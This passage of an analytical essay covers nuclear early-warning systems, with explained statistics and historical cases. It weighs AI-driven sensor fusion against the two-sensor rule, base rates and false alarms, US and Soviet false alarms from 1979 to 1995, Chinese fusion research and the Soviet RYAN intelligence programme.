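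A single model that takes in both infrared and radar data removes the separation between them, so one error in its learned settings can affect the whole assessment. Abdelkader and colleagues make a similar point about hardware, describing a central fusion centre as generally the most accurate arrangement but also a single point of failure.

A fused score can also indicate an attack when one of the sensors contradicts it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that software reports an attack when the base-10 logarithms of the likelihood ratios add up to more than 4. An exceptionally clear infrared signal contributes 6, and a radar that should have detected the missiles but did not contributes −1. The total is 5, so the software reports an attack, whereas dual phenomenology would treat the same readings as unconfirmed. If the likelihood ratios are accurate, the software makes better use of the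 evidence than the rule does. But assigning a ratio of a million to one to a single sensor's signal requires knowing how often that sensor goes badly wrong, and nobody knows this for very rare faults. Dual phenomenology reduces reliance on that estimate.

A strong argument for fusion is that it can keep working when a sensor fails. If an attacker destroyed or jammed a radar early in a war, a strict requirement for two confirmations could not be met in the area it covered. Engineers working on self-driving cars and robots have a comparable problem with cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) describes a detector that keeps working when only one of the two is available. *Robust Multimodal mmWave Beam Prediction under Sensor Degradation* (2026) achieves something similar for wireless networks by randomly blanking out or corrupting one sensor during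 training, so that the model does not learn to depend on it.

Fusion does not guarantee this resilience. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (Mohan, 2026) reports that adding a corrupted sensor can leave a system worse off than using one good sensor alone. Leading systems lost 5 to 16 percentage points on a standard measure of how well they identified objects in a scene. Mohan's design gives less weight to sensors it estimates to be less reliable. The design lost 1.2 points when a sensor failed, compared with about 5 for a strong rival.

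A warning system built this way would still work well with a damaged radar, but it would also keep issuing confident assessments based on infrared alone, which dual phenomenology is meant to prevent. An officer would need to know that the radar had dropped out, and a single score would not show that.

The same applies before a long-range missile rises above the radars' horizon, and faster software cannot shorten that delay. Any confidence score shown before then is based on infrared data, perhaps with some intelligence added, even if the product displaying it combines a dozen sources.

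Saltini and colleagues expect US warning systems to use AI-driven fusion to reduce false alarms and confirm threats faster. They also say that US alerts are subject to the two-sensor rule. Fusion is compatible with this rule as long as the software keeps each sensor's own detection alongside the combined result.

### The Pentagon's request for fusion software

The most detailed public description of what the Pentagon wants from such software is the call for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine", which closed on 24 September 2026. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, wants one product to combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports. The software must display data within five seconds of receiving it, with an objective of two seconds, and handle bursts of up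 to about five gigabytes a minute.

The software should produce alerts with confidence scores, transparent reasoning and a record of where the data came from. Some of its output would go to people as visual displays, and the rest would go directly to other machines through interfaces meant "to drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows". The alerts should work whether an analyst takes part in each step, a person only supervises, or the process is automated.

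The call concerns space and missile threats and does not present the product as a nuclear warning system. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) places it in missile defence, where crews have seconds to decide which incoming missiles to target with scarce interceptors. A mistaken alert there may waste a Patriot missile, while waiting for a second kind of sensor may lead to deaths, so fast fusion is a sensible choice. FORGE's planned move from regional to nuclear warning shows that software can be extended beyond its original use, though there is no public sign of such a plan for this product.

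Listing the sources behind a fused score would address part of the problem, because an officer could check whether radar data had contributed to an alert at all. However, the list would not show how much each source affected the score, or whether the models that processed the sources were trained on the same archive.

Including intelligence reports in the software's score creates another risk of double counting. In the formula, intelligence about an adversary's preparations normally belongs in the prior odds. If the software has already raised its score because of a report that bombers are dispersing, and a commander then finds the score more believable because of the same report, the report has been counted twice. The commander can avoid this only by knowing what went into the score, so the requirement for provenance is at least as important as the one for speed.

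### Evidence from Chinese military research

Richter and Tom base much of their doubt that China follows dual phenomenology on Chinese research into sensor fusion. They cite a design study by Xue Guibin and colleagues, whose military units have links to the Korla Missile Test Complex in Xinjiang. The study aims to make ballistic missile detection faster and more automatic by fusing data from several sensors. They also cite papers from 2017 and 2018, written by overlapping teams with military affiliations, that use AI-assisted models to combine several sensors' measurements of a missile's characteristics into one output.

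Richter and Tom infer from these papers that a fused verdict can make it harder for a command centre to tell which sensor produced which detection. The centre needs this information to apply dual phenomenology. If missiles may be on the way and there is little time to launch a counterstrike, operators might rely on a high-confidence fused verdict instead of waiting for two separate systems to agree. Other Chinese analysts expect AI to help tell real alarms from false ones and to give leaders more time. Richter and Tom conclude that China may prefer this technical remedy to a procedural one, partly because Chinese writers on military AI have worried more about missed attacks than US analysts have.

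Richter and Tom acknowledge that secrecy limits their confidence and that fusing data does not necessarily mean abandoning dual phenomenology. They say their view would be weaker if operators used fused results only as advice and still checked the individual sensors, if software assessed each kind of sensor separately, or if political leaders began to discuss the risk of false alarms more openly. They find few of these signs in Chinese military journals.

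In 2021 a writer in the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. In 2024 Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers raised the readiness of their nuclear forces. Neither statement shows how a Chinese command centre confirms a warning. President Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, but this does not show it either, since a person can base the decision on a single score that combines the sensor data.

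The argument is weakest where it infers from fusion research that safeguards are missing. American engineers study the same techniques, a US commission recommended using AI to combine data from warning sensors, and the Pentagon has now asked industry for a product that does so in seconds. A Chinese analyst who applied Richter and Tom's method to those documents could conclude that the United States was giving up dual phenomenology, although the official US definition still requires two independent sources. Much of what outsiders know about how STRATCOM applies the rule comes from a partly redacted instruction that the US government released seven years after issuing it, and China has released nothing comparable.

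## False alarms and missed attacks

A detector with a low threshold misses few attacks but raises many false alarms, and one with a high threshold does the reverse. In a report to the US Senate, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) called it "a continuing problem" to keep satellites sensitive enough to detect every launch without overwhelming their operators.

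An invented example shows how reducing either false alarms or missed attacks increases the other. Suppose a system keeps its highest score from each day. These scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 on days without an attack and on 5 on days with one. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 day in 44 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1 day in 740 | 2.3% |
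| 4 | 1 day in 32,000 | 16% |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 4 makes false alarms about 40 times rarer and missed attacks seven times more common. A better sensor or classifier can reduce both errors by moving the two curves apart. If the scores on attack days centred on 7, a threshold of 4 would still produce a false alarm on 1 day in 32,000 but would miss only 0.1 per cent of attacks.

How strong a warning must be to justify a response depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let *q* be the probability that an attack is real, *H*<sub>F</sub> the harm from responding to a false alarm and *H*<sub>M</sub> the harm from failing to respond to a real attack. Responding has the lower expected harm when *q* is greater than *H*<sub>F</sub>/(*H*<sub>F</sub> + *H*<sub>M</sub>). If a mistaken response would be 99 times as bad as a missed attack, leaders should wait until they are 99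 per cent sure. If the response is a minor precaution, and missing an attack would be 99 times as bad as taking it needlessly, a 1 per cent chance may be enough.

Requiring sensors to agree has much the same effect as raising the threshold. In *Bolt Out of the Blue* (War on the Rocks, 2018), Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley complain that the software behind US nuclear-detonation sensors may not report an event until several sensors detect it. If two independent sensors each detect 90 per cent of explosions, at least one will detect 99 per cent of them, but both will detect only 81 per cent. Dual phenomenology reduces false alarms but causes a similar loss in detection.

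### How likely an alarm is to be real

The two error rates do not settle whether to believe an alarm. That also depends on the base rate, which is how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Bayes' theorem, the same formula that combines evidence from several sensors, gives the answer:

P(attack given alarm) = *p*·*h* / (*p*·*h* + (1 − *p*)·*f*)

Here *p* is the base rate, *h* is the detection rate (the share of attacks that set off an alarm) and *f* is the false-alarm rate (the share of attack-free days on which an alarm sounds). The numerator is the chance that an attack occurs and sets off an alarm, and the denominator is the chance of an alarm for any reason.

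Suppose two warning systems both detect 99 per cent of attacks, but the older one raises a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000 and the newer one on 1 day in 100,000. Suppose also that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million in peacetime and one in 1,000 in a severe crisis.

| Chance that an alarm is real | Older system (*f* = 1 in 1,000) | Newer system (*f* = 1 in 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
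| Peacetime (*p* = 1 in 1,000,000) | 0.1% | 9% |
| Crisis (*p* = 1 in 1,000) | 50% | 99% |

The older system catches 99 attacks in 100, but only about one in 1,000 of its peacetime alarms would be real, because attacks are so rare. In a billion peacetime days there would be 1,000 attacks, 990 of which would trigger an alarm, and about a million false alarms.

The crisis changes the result more than the better equipment does. In peacetime, a hundredfold cut in false alarms raises the chance that an alarm is real from 0.1 to 9 per cent, while a crisis raises it to 50 per cent with no change to the equipment. No sensor measures *p*, so people estimate it from intelligence and their reading of the adversary, and any mistake carries through to the result. If leaders put *p* at one in 1,000 when the true figure is one in 100,000, they will be 99 per cent sure that an alarm from the newer system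 is real when the actual chance is 50 per cent.

The detection rate, *h*, has little effect on how likely an alarm is to be real. If *h* fell from 99 to 90 per cent, the chance that an alarm from the older system was real during the crisis would drop only from 50 to 47 per cent. The detection rate matters more when there is no alarm. During the crisis, a day without an alarm lowers the chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 if *h* is 99 per cent, but only to 1 in 10,000 if *h* is 90 per cent.

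A low base rate can also lead people to miss an attack that their sensors have detected. Nuño and Standley recall that two US Army privates saw more than 50 aircraft approaching Hawaii on radar on 7 December 1941. The privates tested the equipment, found no fault and reported the aircraft to headquarters, which told them these were friendly bombers, but they were Japanese aircraft on their way to Pearl Harbor. Nuño and Standley fear that today's watch officers, who also think a surprise attack very unlikely, would look for harmless explanations in the same way. An officer who dismissed every peacetime alarm from the older system above would be right 999 times in 1,000, but would also dismiss the real attack.

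### American alarms in 1979 and 1980

US officers had to make such judgements often. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979, about four a day, and 2,159 in the first half of 1980, about 12 a day. Staff held these conferences when a sensor picked up something other than a threatening or ambiguous launch, or when someone had changed a sensor's position or settings. A further 78 conferences in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 dealt with detections that might have threatened North America, an average of about one every four days over the 18 months.

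Officers resolved nearly all of these immediately, so it would be misleading to count them all as false alarms. Only four led to a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior officers, and none led to a "missile attack conference", which would have brought in the president. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, lists a fifth threat assessment conference on 6 June 1980. NORAD talking points published by the National Security Archive record only a missile display conference that day, so four is probably correct.

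The four conferences had very different causes. In March 1980 the sensors correctly tracked real Soviet missiles on a training launch. Two others followed computer faults. Only the October 1979 alarm at Mount Hebo came from a sensor system misidentifying an object, the body of an old rocket about to fall out of a low orbit. William Odom, the White House military assistant, took the Pentagon's call at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

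A learned classifier could plausibly have helped at Mount Hebo, because falling rocket bodies are common and any training archive would include their tracks. Better records of known space objects might also have helped. NORAD catalogued more than 4,000 objects, but GAO found that NORAD's computers were too weak to run the most accurate tracking calculations on most of them.

### Test data and a faulty chip

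On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then controlled US bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD was testing new computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live display. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

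The sensors exposed the error, as satellites had still not confirmed an attack after six minutes, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later led the CIA, gives a more alarming version in his memoirs. In it, Odom wakes the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report first 250 and then 2,200 missiles, and calls again with the correction a minute before Brzezinski plans to call the president. The details may be unreliable, because Gates was retelling Brzezinski's account and neither number matches the 1,400 on the screens.

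A learned classifier would probably have made no difference. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the simulated attack was designed to have all the marks of a full-scale strike on command centres, bombers and missiles. A classifier that analysed the displayed tracks would have classified them as a real attack. One that analysed the sensor data would have correctly found no missiles, but the sensors already showed none, because the false data entered the system after the sensors. NORAD's remedy was a separate $16 million test centre. It had asked for an isolated test computer before the alarm but could not get the money.

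A fault in NORAD's communications equipment caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD continuously tested its lines to the other command posts by sending a message in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June, a faulty 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, and sent its bomber crews to start their engines.

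Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why all the command posts decided within minutes that the data was wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence expected in an attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. Three days later engineers set up the computers as they had been on 3 June to reproduce the fault. It recurred, and the SAC crews started their engines again. In July Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote to President Carter that the chip had not failed again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

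The officers noticed the strange numbers themselves, though anomaly-detection software might also have flagged them, and NORAD had a simpler way to fix the problem. It added an error-checking code, which shows whether a message has changed in transmission, and stopped using blank attack warnings to test its lines. It also gave its own command post a display of what it was sending to the others, which the post previously couldn't see. SAC had a rule to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. After June, its duty officer had, in most conditions, to compare NORAD's message with the data coming straight from the sensors, which in effect raised SAC's threshold even for this minor precaution.

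Officials disagreed about how dangerous these episodes were. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, since people had judged the data correctly at every step. GAO testified in 1985 that the false warnings of those years had brought US forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officers might have gone further if the alarms had come during serious tension with Moscow or coincided with Soviet missile tests. Bayes' theorem supports his argument, because an attack is more likely in a crisis and the same warning would therefore have been more credible.

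A false alarm can also raise the other side's estimate of *p*. In 1980 reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert, mistake it for preparation to attack, and put their own forces on alert. One official would not rule it out and hoped that the Soviet Union had "the safeguards we do".

### The Soviet satellites and the Norwegian rocket

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 began with the satellite sensors. The satellites had only recently entered service and, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains, used a different method from the American ones. They viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rising plume would show against the blackness of space. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the clouds and a satellite lined up, and the system mistook reflected sunlight for five missiles.

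According to bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, the report passed every prescribed check, and the regulations required Stanislav Petrov to send it on as a warning. He had reason to doubt it because it showed so few missiles and because, as Messmer (2025) points out in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, he knew that the system was new and little tested. Both reasons fit the formula, since an untested system may have a high *f* and a real attack would seldom look like five missiles. Much of what the public knows about that night comes from Petrov's later interviews.

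Telling sunlight from a rocket plume is the kind of task learned classifiers are built for, so this is the strongest historical case for using one. But the satellites were so new that an archive would have held few, if any, examples of sunlight from that angle, and a classifier trained on it could have made the same mistake. Engineers would have had a better chance of preventing the error by working out the effect in advance. Richter and Tom cite more recent work of this kind, studies from 2019 and 2020 by engineers connected with China's Air Force Early Warning Academy on what causes false alarms in infrared warning satellites. Such studies can supply simulated training examples, but only for causes that someone has thought of. In October 1960, a new American radar in Greenland reported dozens of missiles after picking up echoes from the rising moon.

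In the Norwegian case the sensors worked correctly. On 25 January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a rocket climbing over the Norwegian Sea, on a path that at first resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. It was a research rocket, launched from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights, and was larger than those usually launched there. Norway had notified the Russian government weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which links the president to the military command, for the first time. Some minutes of tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Some specialists doubt that the alert was as serious as Yeltsin implied.

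A classifier trained on similar launches might have recognised the rocket. It might equally have confirmed the crews' fears, since research rockets, like satellite launchers, can resemble missiles early in flight. The launch had been announced in a letter, but the crews did not have that information. Software that checked each new track against a list of announced launches would have been more useful, and it would not have needed machine learning.

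### Whether AI can reduce both errors

Some scholars expect AI to make nuclear weapons less dangerous, partly by improving warning. According to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025), these scholars, including Cox and Williams in *The Unavoidable Technology* (2021), argue that effective systems could detect attacks sooner and more accurately. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) also predicts that better detection will reduce nuclear risk if states implement it properly. However, SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) warns that greater reliance on AI may create risks from both false positives and false negatives.

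The optimists' claim makes sense, because a classifier that better separates attacks from everything else reduces both false alarms and missed attacks. Northrop Grumman's trial provides some evidence for it, but operators already dismiss nearly all of the false tracks that the software removed. Software that removes these easy cases will not necessarily remove the few false alarms that survive human scrutiny and reach senior officers.

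Better classification also does not prevent false alarms that have other causes. Of the five alarms described above, two began in computers or communications equipment and one with a lost letter. If misclassified sensor data caused half of a system's false alarms, preventing 80 per cent of those would reduce the total by 40 per cent, and even a perfect classifier would reduce it by only 50 per cent. New software may also introduce new faults.

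Nobody could confirm from experience that a system was as good as the newer one in the table. If a system runs for *n* days without a false alarm, the usual statistical rule puts its daily false-alarm rate below about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. Ten years without a false alarm would show only that the daily rate was below about 1 in 1,200. Showing that it was below 1 in 100,000 would take more than 800 years. The detection rate for a large nuclear attack would be even harder to confirm, because no such attack has ever happened.

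Even good estimates from peacetime may not hold in a crisis, when they matter most. Messmer regards the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. This difference, known as distribution shift, can raise *f*, lower *h* or do both, and developers' peacetime tests would not show it.

Confidence scores can also mislead, because developers often train a classifier on data in which real missiles are far more common than they are in life. Suppose that half the training cases were attacks, and that the classifier gives accurate probabilities for that mix. A score of 0.999 then means that the evidence favours an attack by 999 to 1. With the base rates in the table, the true probability of an attack would be 0.1 per cent in peacetime and 50 per cent in a crisis. The software can correct its score only if somebody supplies a value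 for *p*, and an officer who sees the corrected score needs to know that value.

The score may be too high even for the training mix, especially in an unfamiliar case. If the evidence behind that 0.999 favoured an attack by only 99 to 1, the correct score would be 0.99. The two scores look almost the same, but with the lower one, the chance of a real attack in the crisis would be 9 per cent instead of 50.

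People may also believe rarer alarms more readily. The older system in the example raises a false alarm about every three years, so an officer with a long career might see several. The newer one raises a false alarm about every 270 years, so hardly any officer would see one. Some extra belief is justified, since a peacetime alarm from the newer system is about 90 times as likely to be real, but ten out of 11 such alarms would still be false.

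Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, describe how operators could come to think a warning system is more accurate than it is. Because attacks almost never happen, the system is right nearly every day when it reports none. A system that could not detect anything would have the same record. The Arms Control Association, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, similarly worries that AI may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive.

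The danger from false alarms depends on how often they happen and how likely leaders are to act on one. Suppose an older system gives one false alarm every 1,000 days, and leaders would act on 1 in 10,000 of them. That makes one mistaken response every 10 million days on average. Now suppose a newer system gives one false alarm every 100,000 days, but leaders trust it enough to act on 1 in 50. Mistaken responses would then come every 5 million days on average, twice as often as before. These figures are invented, and no one has measured how leaders' trust changes as alarms become rarer. But fewer false alarms reduce the danger only if trust grows more slowly than false alarms decline, and better engineering cannot guarantee that.

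### Chinese research on missed attacks

A state that fears a missed attack more than a false alarm will want a lower alarm threshold. The most often cited evidence that China may be such a state is *Fear of False Negatives* (Saalman 2018), a review of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI and autonomy. Richter and Tom cite it for their point that Chinese writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about false negatives.

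Missed attacks might weigh more heavily in Beijing because China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, so an undetected first strike could destroy a larger share of its ability to retaliate. In the formula for when to respond, that means a higher *C*<sub>M</sub>. A government that thought a missed attack nine times as bad as a mistaken response would respond to an alarm with a 10 per cent chance of being real, while one that thought the two equally bad would wait for a 50 per cent chance.

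The 904 texts are weak evidence that China's leaders reason this way. Saalman called the review preliminary and found that most of the research was about modest improvements to existing military equipment. The texts came from an armoured forces academy, a naval aviation institute, and missile and electronics organisations, among others. Engineers who design targeting systems have reason to worry about missing targets, whatever their government thinks about nuclear warning.

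Later evidence is mixed. Besides the studies of infrared satellites, Richter and Tom cite a 2021 proposal by three Chinese researchers to reduce false alarms by combining several radar scans. But they note that a 2020 military textbook calls for rapid response and contains very little about false alarms, and that the director of an office in a Rocket Force research academy won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. Chinese engineers clearly study false alarms, but it is less clear that commanders would accept a slower response to avoid them.

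### Errors that an adversary causes

All these calculations treat errors as accidents that happen at a steady rate, but an adversary may cause them on purpose, by faking an attack or hiding a real one. Falcone and colleagues think a major nuclear power would be more likely to hide an attack, to leave its opponent less time to respond. They expect false signals to come from a weaker state or a terrorist group that wanted to provoke a war between others.

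Past error rates are a poor guide when someone may be trying to cause a false alarm. A record of one false alarm in 1,000 days reflects accidental causes such as sunlight, debris and failing chips, which don't depend on whether there is a crisis. Someone who wanted to cause a false alarm would probably do it during a crisis, when leaders are most likely to believe it. Suppose that on each day of the crisis in the table there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone creates a convincing false attack. The chance that an alarm from the newer system is real would fall from 99 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than for the older system without interference.

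A lack of alarms is less reassuring if an attacker may be able to blind the system. In the same crisis, if an attacker had an even chance of doing so, a day without an alarm would lower the probability of an attack only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,000. With a 99 per cent detection rate, the probability would fall to 1 in 100,000.

An adversary could also create false alarms to make a missed attack more likely. Nuño and Standley warn that officers embarrassed by contrived false alarms will be slow to declare a real emergency. Senators Hart and Goldwater had a similar worry in 1980. The command posts had recognised the June data as false, but there had been "an air of confusion" while they looked for its source, and the senators asked whether the same crews could have handled a real attack that followed the false data.

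## How automated intelligence analysis judges an adversary's intentions

Leaders believe an alarm more readily if they already thought an attack was likely. Much of that prior judgment comes from strategic warning, which intelligence analysts have long produced from lists of indicators. Software can now help with every stage of this work, but it is much better at detecting that launchers have left their base than at working out why.

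### Lists of indicators

An indicator is something an adversary would probably do before an attack and would be less likely to do otherwise. Analysts draw up a list of indicators by working backwards from the attack. A state preparing to use mobile missiles would have to take warheads out of storage, send launchers away from their garrisons and give the crews orders. Its leaders might cancel trips or move to bunkers. The analysts decide which satellite, listening post or agent could observe each step. They then record what is normal and watch for changes.

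Some indicators have no obvious connection with war. Soviet army units used to help bring in the harvest. According to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, they stopped in the early 1980s for the first time since before the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia.

An indicator's value, like a sensor report's, depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often it appears before an attack than at other times. Suppose that lights burn late in a defence ministry on 90 per cent of nights before an attack and on 30 per cent of other nights. Seeing them triples the odds of an attack. Ten independent indicators of that strength would multiply the odds by about 59,000, enough to raise a one-in-a-million chance to about 6 per cent. But a large exercise or a diplomatic crisis could lead to late working, a full car park and cancelled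 leave all at once. If one such event sets off all ten indicators, together they provide little more evidence than a single indicator would.

The best indicators are expensive actions with few peaceful explanations, such as moving warheads out of storage. But a state whose forces are always ready may launch a surprise attack without taking any such action. The Advisory Board cites a US estimate that 95 per cent of Soviet silo-based missiles could launch within several minutes. An attack using only those missiles would have required few visible preparations.

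### What software does at each stage

SIPRI's June 2025 paper by Chernavskikh and Palayer divides military decision-support systems by function. Descriptive systems organise and present information, predictive systems anticipate events, and prescriptive systems recommend actions. Most software for strategic warning is labelled descriptive.

| Stage | What software can do | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
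| Collection | Choose which sites to photograph and which intercepted messages to keep | It finds more activity where it looks more often |
| Translation | Turn foreign speech and text into the analyst's language | "We may have to leave" becomes "we have to leave" |
| Image recognition | Find and count launchers, aircraft and vehicles | It counts a decoy or a lorry as a launcher |
| Anomaly detection | Learn normal activity and flag departures from it | It flags an exercise as readily as a mobilisation |
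| Summary | Condense hundreds of reports into a page | It leaves out doubts and sources |
| Forecast | Estimate the chance of an attack in a given period | It gives a precise figure based on thin evidence |

The first five stages are descriptive and the last is predictive. A prescriptive system would also suggest actions, such as putting bombers on alert.

Software already helps analysts greatly by reading intercepted messages and comparing satellite images in quantities no staff could handle. It can also measure what is normal, which earlier analysts often had to guess. If launchers leave a garrison every October, a program with ten years of images can show that this October's departure fits the pattern.

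Anomaly detection produces more false alarms as the number of indicators grows. If a program tracks 292 indicators and each has a 1 per cent chance of looking abnormal on an ordinary day, it will raise about three flags a day when nothing is happening. Analysts can require several flags at once before treating them as a warning, but a national holiday or a storm may cause several together. The program can measure how unusual an event is, but that does not show whether the event is hostile.

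Descriptions can also contain forecasts. If forty launchers have left their garrison, a report that they "have deployed to firing positions" adds a purpose to the observation. SIPRI warns that the wording and layout of a system's output can lead decision-makers to escalatory conclusions even when the system recommends nothing, and that people may overestimate software that communicates in fluent ordinary language. Requiring AI to only describe the situation therefore offers less protection than it seems to.

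### The Soviet RYAN programme

The Soviet programme RYAN is the best-documented attempt to use computers for strategic warning of nuclear attack. Its name is a Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack", and some documents call it VRYAN, adding the initial of the Russian word for "surprise". Most of what outsiders know about it comes from defectors, the archives of former Soviet allies and declassified American studies.

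It began with a computer model that, according to the Advisory Board, the KGB (the Soviet security and intelligence service) developed in the 1970s to measure the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of power. Military and economic specialists built a large database of weighted factors, reportedly choosing military, political and economic ones that they thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, labour and natural resources.

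The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100. The model's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike with a score of 60 and would have a comfortable margin at 70. They regarded 40 as the critical threshold. Below it, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The KGB had hoped that Soviet technology would improve the Soviet score, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45.

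This score measured strength, and the KGB's analysts inferred intention from it by assuming that the United States might attack if it became decisively superior. The Board's evidence suggests that Soviet fears about vulnerability had some basis. In American simulations the Board cites, Soviet forces hit by a surprise attack could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans required. But even a correct estimate of what American missiles could do would not have shown that any president meant to fire them.

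The Board did not know how much the model influenced the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee. It found no evidence of contingency plans based on the scores, but it suspected that the leaders, most of whom had trained as engineers, found a numerical and apparently scientific measure appealing.

In May 1981 RYAN also became an intelligence-gathering operation. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a closed meeting of its officers that the United States was preparing for a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB and the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, were to look for signs of it. Andropov gave a new KGB institute until November to send instructions to stations abroad, and some officers thought the rush produced badly designed requirements.

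In *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study for the CIA, Fischer (1997) could not establish exactly what prompted the order. He points to American naval and air operations near Soviet borders, some of which used deception to evade Soviet warning systems, and to the memory of the German invasion in June 1941. Stalin had received many accurate warnings of that invasion but explained them away, partly because he assumed Hitler would issue an ultimatum first. Fischer thinks later leaders concluded from this that it was safer to assume the worst, and RYAN's instructions stated this explicitly.

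### RYAN's indicators and reports

Many of the indicators were reasonable. KGB stations had to watch for consultations among NATO governments, changes in military communications, unusual troop movements and faster maintenance of nuclear missiles. Soviet planners expected seven to ten days to pass between a preliminary NATO decision to attack and the attack, which would leave time for such signs to appear.

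Other indicators were strange. Headquarters told the London station to monitor the price that blood banks paid donors, which it expected to rise as hospitals built up stocks, even though British donors are not paid. The station also had to look for mass slaughter of cattle and cold storage of the meat. Fischer compares this with a Soviet survey of mutton prices in German-occupied Europe before the 1941 invasion. Soviet intelligence expected the Germans to slaughter sheep to make coats for a winter campaign, which would flood the market with cheap mutton. Hitler expected to win by autumn and made no winter preparations, so the sign never appeared.

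*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) gives further examples from East German files. Officers were to note full car parks at government buildings, officials suddenly leaving dinners, and museums closing to move their collections. According to the Advisory Board, they also had to track the movement of gold, fine jewellery and rare paintings. Nearly all these things could happen before a war, but most could also happen for other reasons, and nothing in these accounts shows that the KGB had measured how often they did.

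In February 1983, KGB headquarters told its stations that the work had become especially urgent. The United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and the KGB calculated that they could reach long-range targets in the Soviet Union in four to six minutes. A launch from the United States would leave roughly 20 minutes to react. Stations now had to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing. The Board says the KGB had never required such "negative" reports before.

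Regular negative reports are sensible because they show that someone looked, but in London the demand for reports distorted them. None of the political officers who concentrated on RYAN believed an attack was imminent, and two told the head of the station that Moscow was mistaken. They thought the station might be partly to blame because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters. Moscow could then mistake reports prompted by its own fears for fresh evidence. Miles quotes the Board, which called this a "self-reinforcing cycle".

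Soviet allies also took part. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, set up a round-the-clock situation centre with a direct link to Moscow to monitor a catalogue of indicators. Fischer quotes Wolf as later calling the work "a burdensome waste of time" that he could not refuse. A service's participation therefore did not mean that it had independently concluded there was a danger.

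Accounts differ on how much of this a computer processed. Miles argues that in 1983 RYAN was still a research project on using computers to analyse intelligence. A KGB research institute housed it, and in October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, said the "central and fundamental decisions" about it had yet to be taken. The final list of 292 indicators dates only from 1986, when officials still thought the technology needed significant improvement. Some officials were sceptical of the whole idea. Vadim Zagladin, a senior Communist Party official, remarked that American computers had mistaken geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks.

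Miles and the Board probably describe different parts of the RYAN programme. A model that scored the balance of power could have been running while scientists were still working out how to combine reports about car parks and blood banks. Those reports were certainly being collected, whatever the state of the software. RYAN is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a computer judges intentions, but better evidence of how a demand for data can change what people report.

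### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which command staffs practised the release of nuclear weapons. That year they tested new release procedures and simulated moving forces through each stage of alert. The original plan gave roles to senior officials, including the president, but planners later changed it.

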